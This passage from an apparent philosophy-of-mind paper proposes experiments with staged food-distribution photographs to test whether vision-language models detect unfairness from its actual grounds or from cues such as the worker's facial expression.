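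We also can't assume that the models themselves are free of emotion, because researchers have found internal representations of emotions in language models. A representation of fear need not be fear, just as a doctor can think about grief without grieving. But on many theories emotions include more than feelings, and if such a representation changes what a model detects and the verdicts it gives, it functions partly as an emotion does. Anyone using a vision-language model as an example of David would need to show that its verdicts do not depend on these representations, for instance by suppressing them and checking whether the model still identifies the same wrongs.

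### A test that separates wrongs from ratings

People usually condemn a scene because of features that make it wrong. A model could match their judgments by responding to those features or to something that merely accompanies them, such as scowling faces. To find out which, researchers need scenes that contain one without the other.

Audi's case of the unequal boxes would work well. Actors could stage food distributions in which each person in the queue wears a badge showing how many people they are collecting for. A distribution is fair if the number of boxes each person receives matches the number on their badge. In the first set of photographs, the worker handing out the food scowls when the distribution is unfair and smiles when it is fair. People rate these photographs with plenty of time to read the badges, and the researchers train a model on their ratings.

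In the second set, some workers smile while handing out too little and others scowl while being fair. New raters see each photograph for half a second, which is too short to read the badges, so their verdicts will probably follow the worker's face, and the researchers would check that they do. Each photograph then has two possible answers, one from the raters and one from the badges and boxes. The model is responding to base properties if its verdicts follow the badges and boxes, but has learned which pictures people condemn if they follow the face.

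A second part would also work on models that the researchers have not trained. It could follow Yang and colleagues, who vary one feature of a scene at a time. Changing a single badge from 2 to 5 can make a fair distribution unfair while altering very little of the picture, whereas changing the weather, the clothes and the background alters most of the picture without affecting the fairness. The researchers could also cover the badges, as Park and colleagues covered whole pictures. A model that relies on the badges should then become unsure, and covering a similar patch of wall should make no difference. In a separate conversation, the researchers would ask the model what the badges show, to distinguish a model that misread a badge from one that read it and ignored it.

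Some of the scenes should also be unusual, since a model may have learned from its training that queues for food are generally orderly and fair. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, built a benchmark from pictures that violate common expectations, so a model can't succeed by relying on what usually goes together. Similar scenes here might show a cheerful birthday party where one child gets no cake, or a grim-looking prison canteen where everyone gets exactly what they need. They would show whether a model that had learned about boxes and badges could recognise the same kind of unfairness when it looked completely different.

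A model that passed would meet the attentional condition, at least for fairness, and would go some way towards meeting McGrath's and Lyons's. Passing would not show that the model was conscious. It also would not explain why the model had learned the *right* connection between need and fairness, because the researchers decided in advance what counts as fair, so Crow's challenge applies to machines as well as people.

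The researchers could also look for signs of whether the model was perceiving the unfairness or inferring it. They could check whether the image encoder's output already contained information about the unfairness, before the model received any question. If it did, the model would be more like the forester who sees that a tree is a pine. If the output contained information only about the badges and the boxes, and information about the unfairness appeared after the language model combined them, the model would be more like Marie, the physicist who sees a trail and concludes that a proton has gone by.
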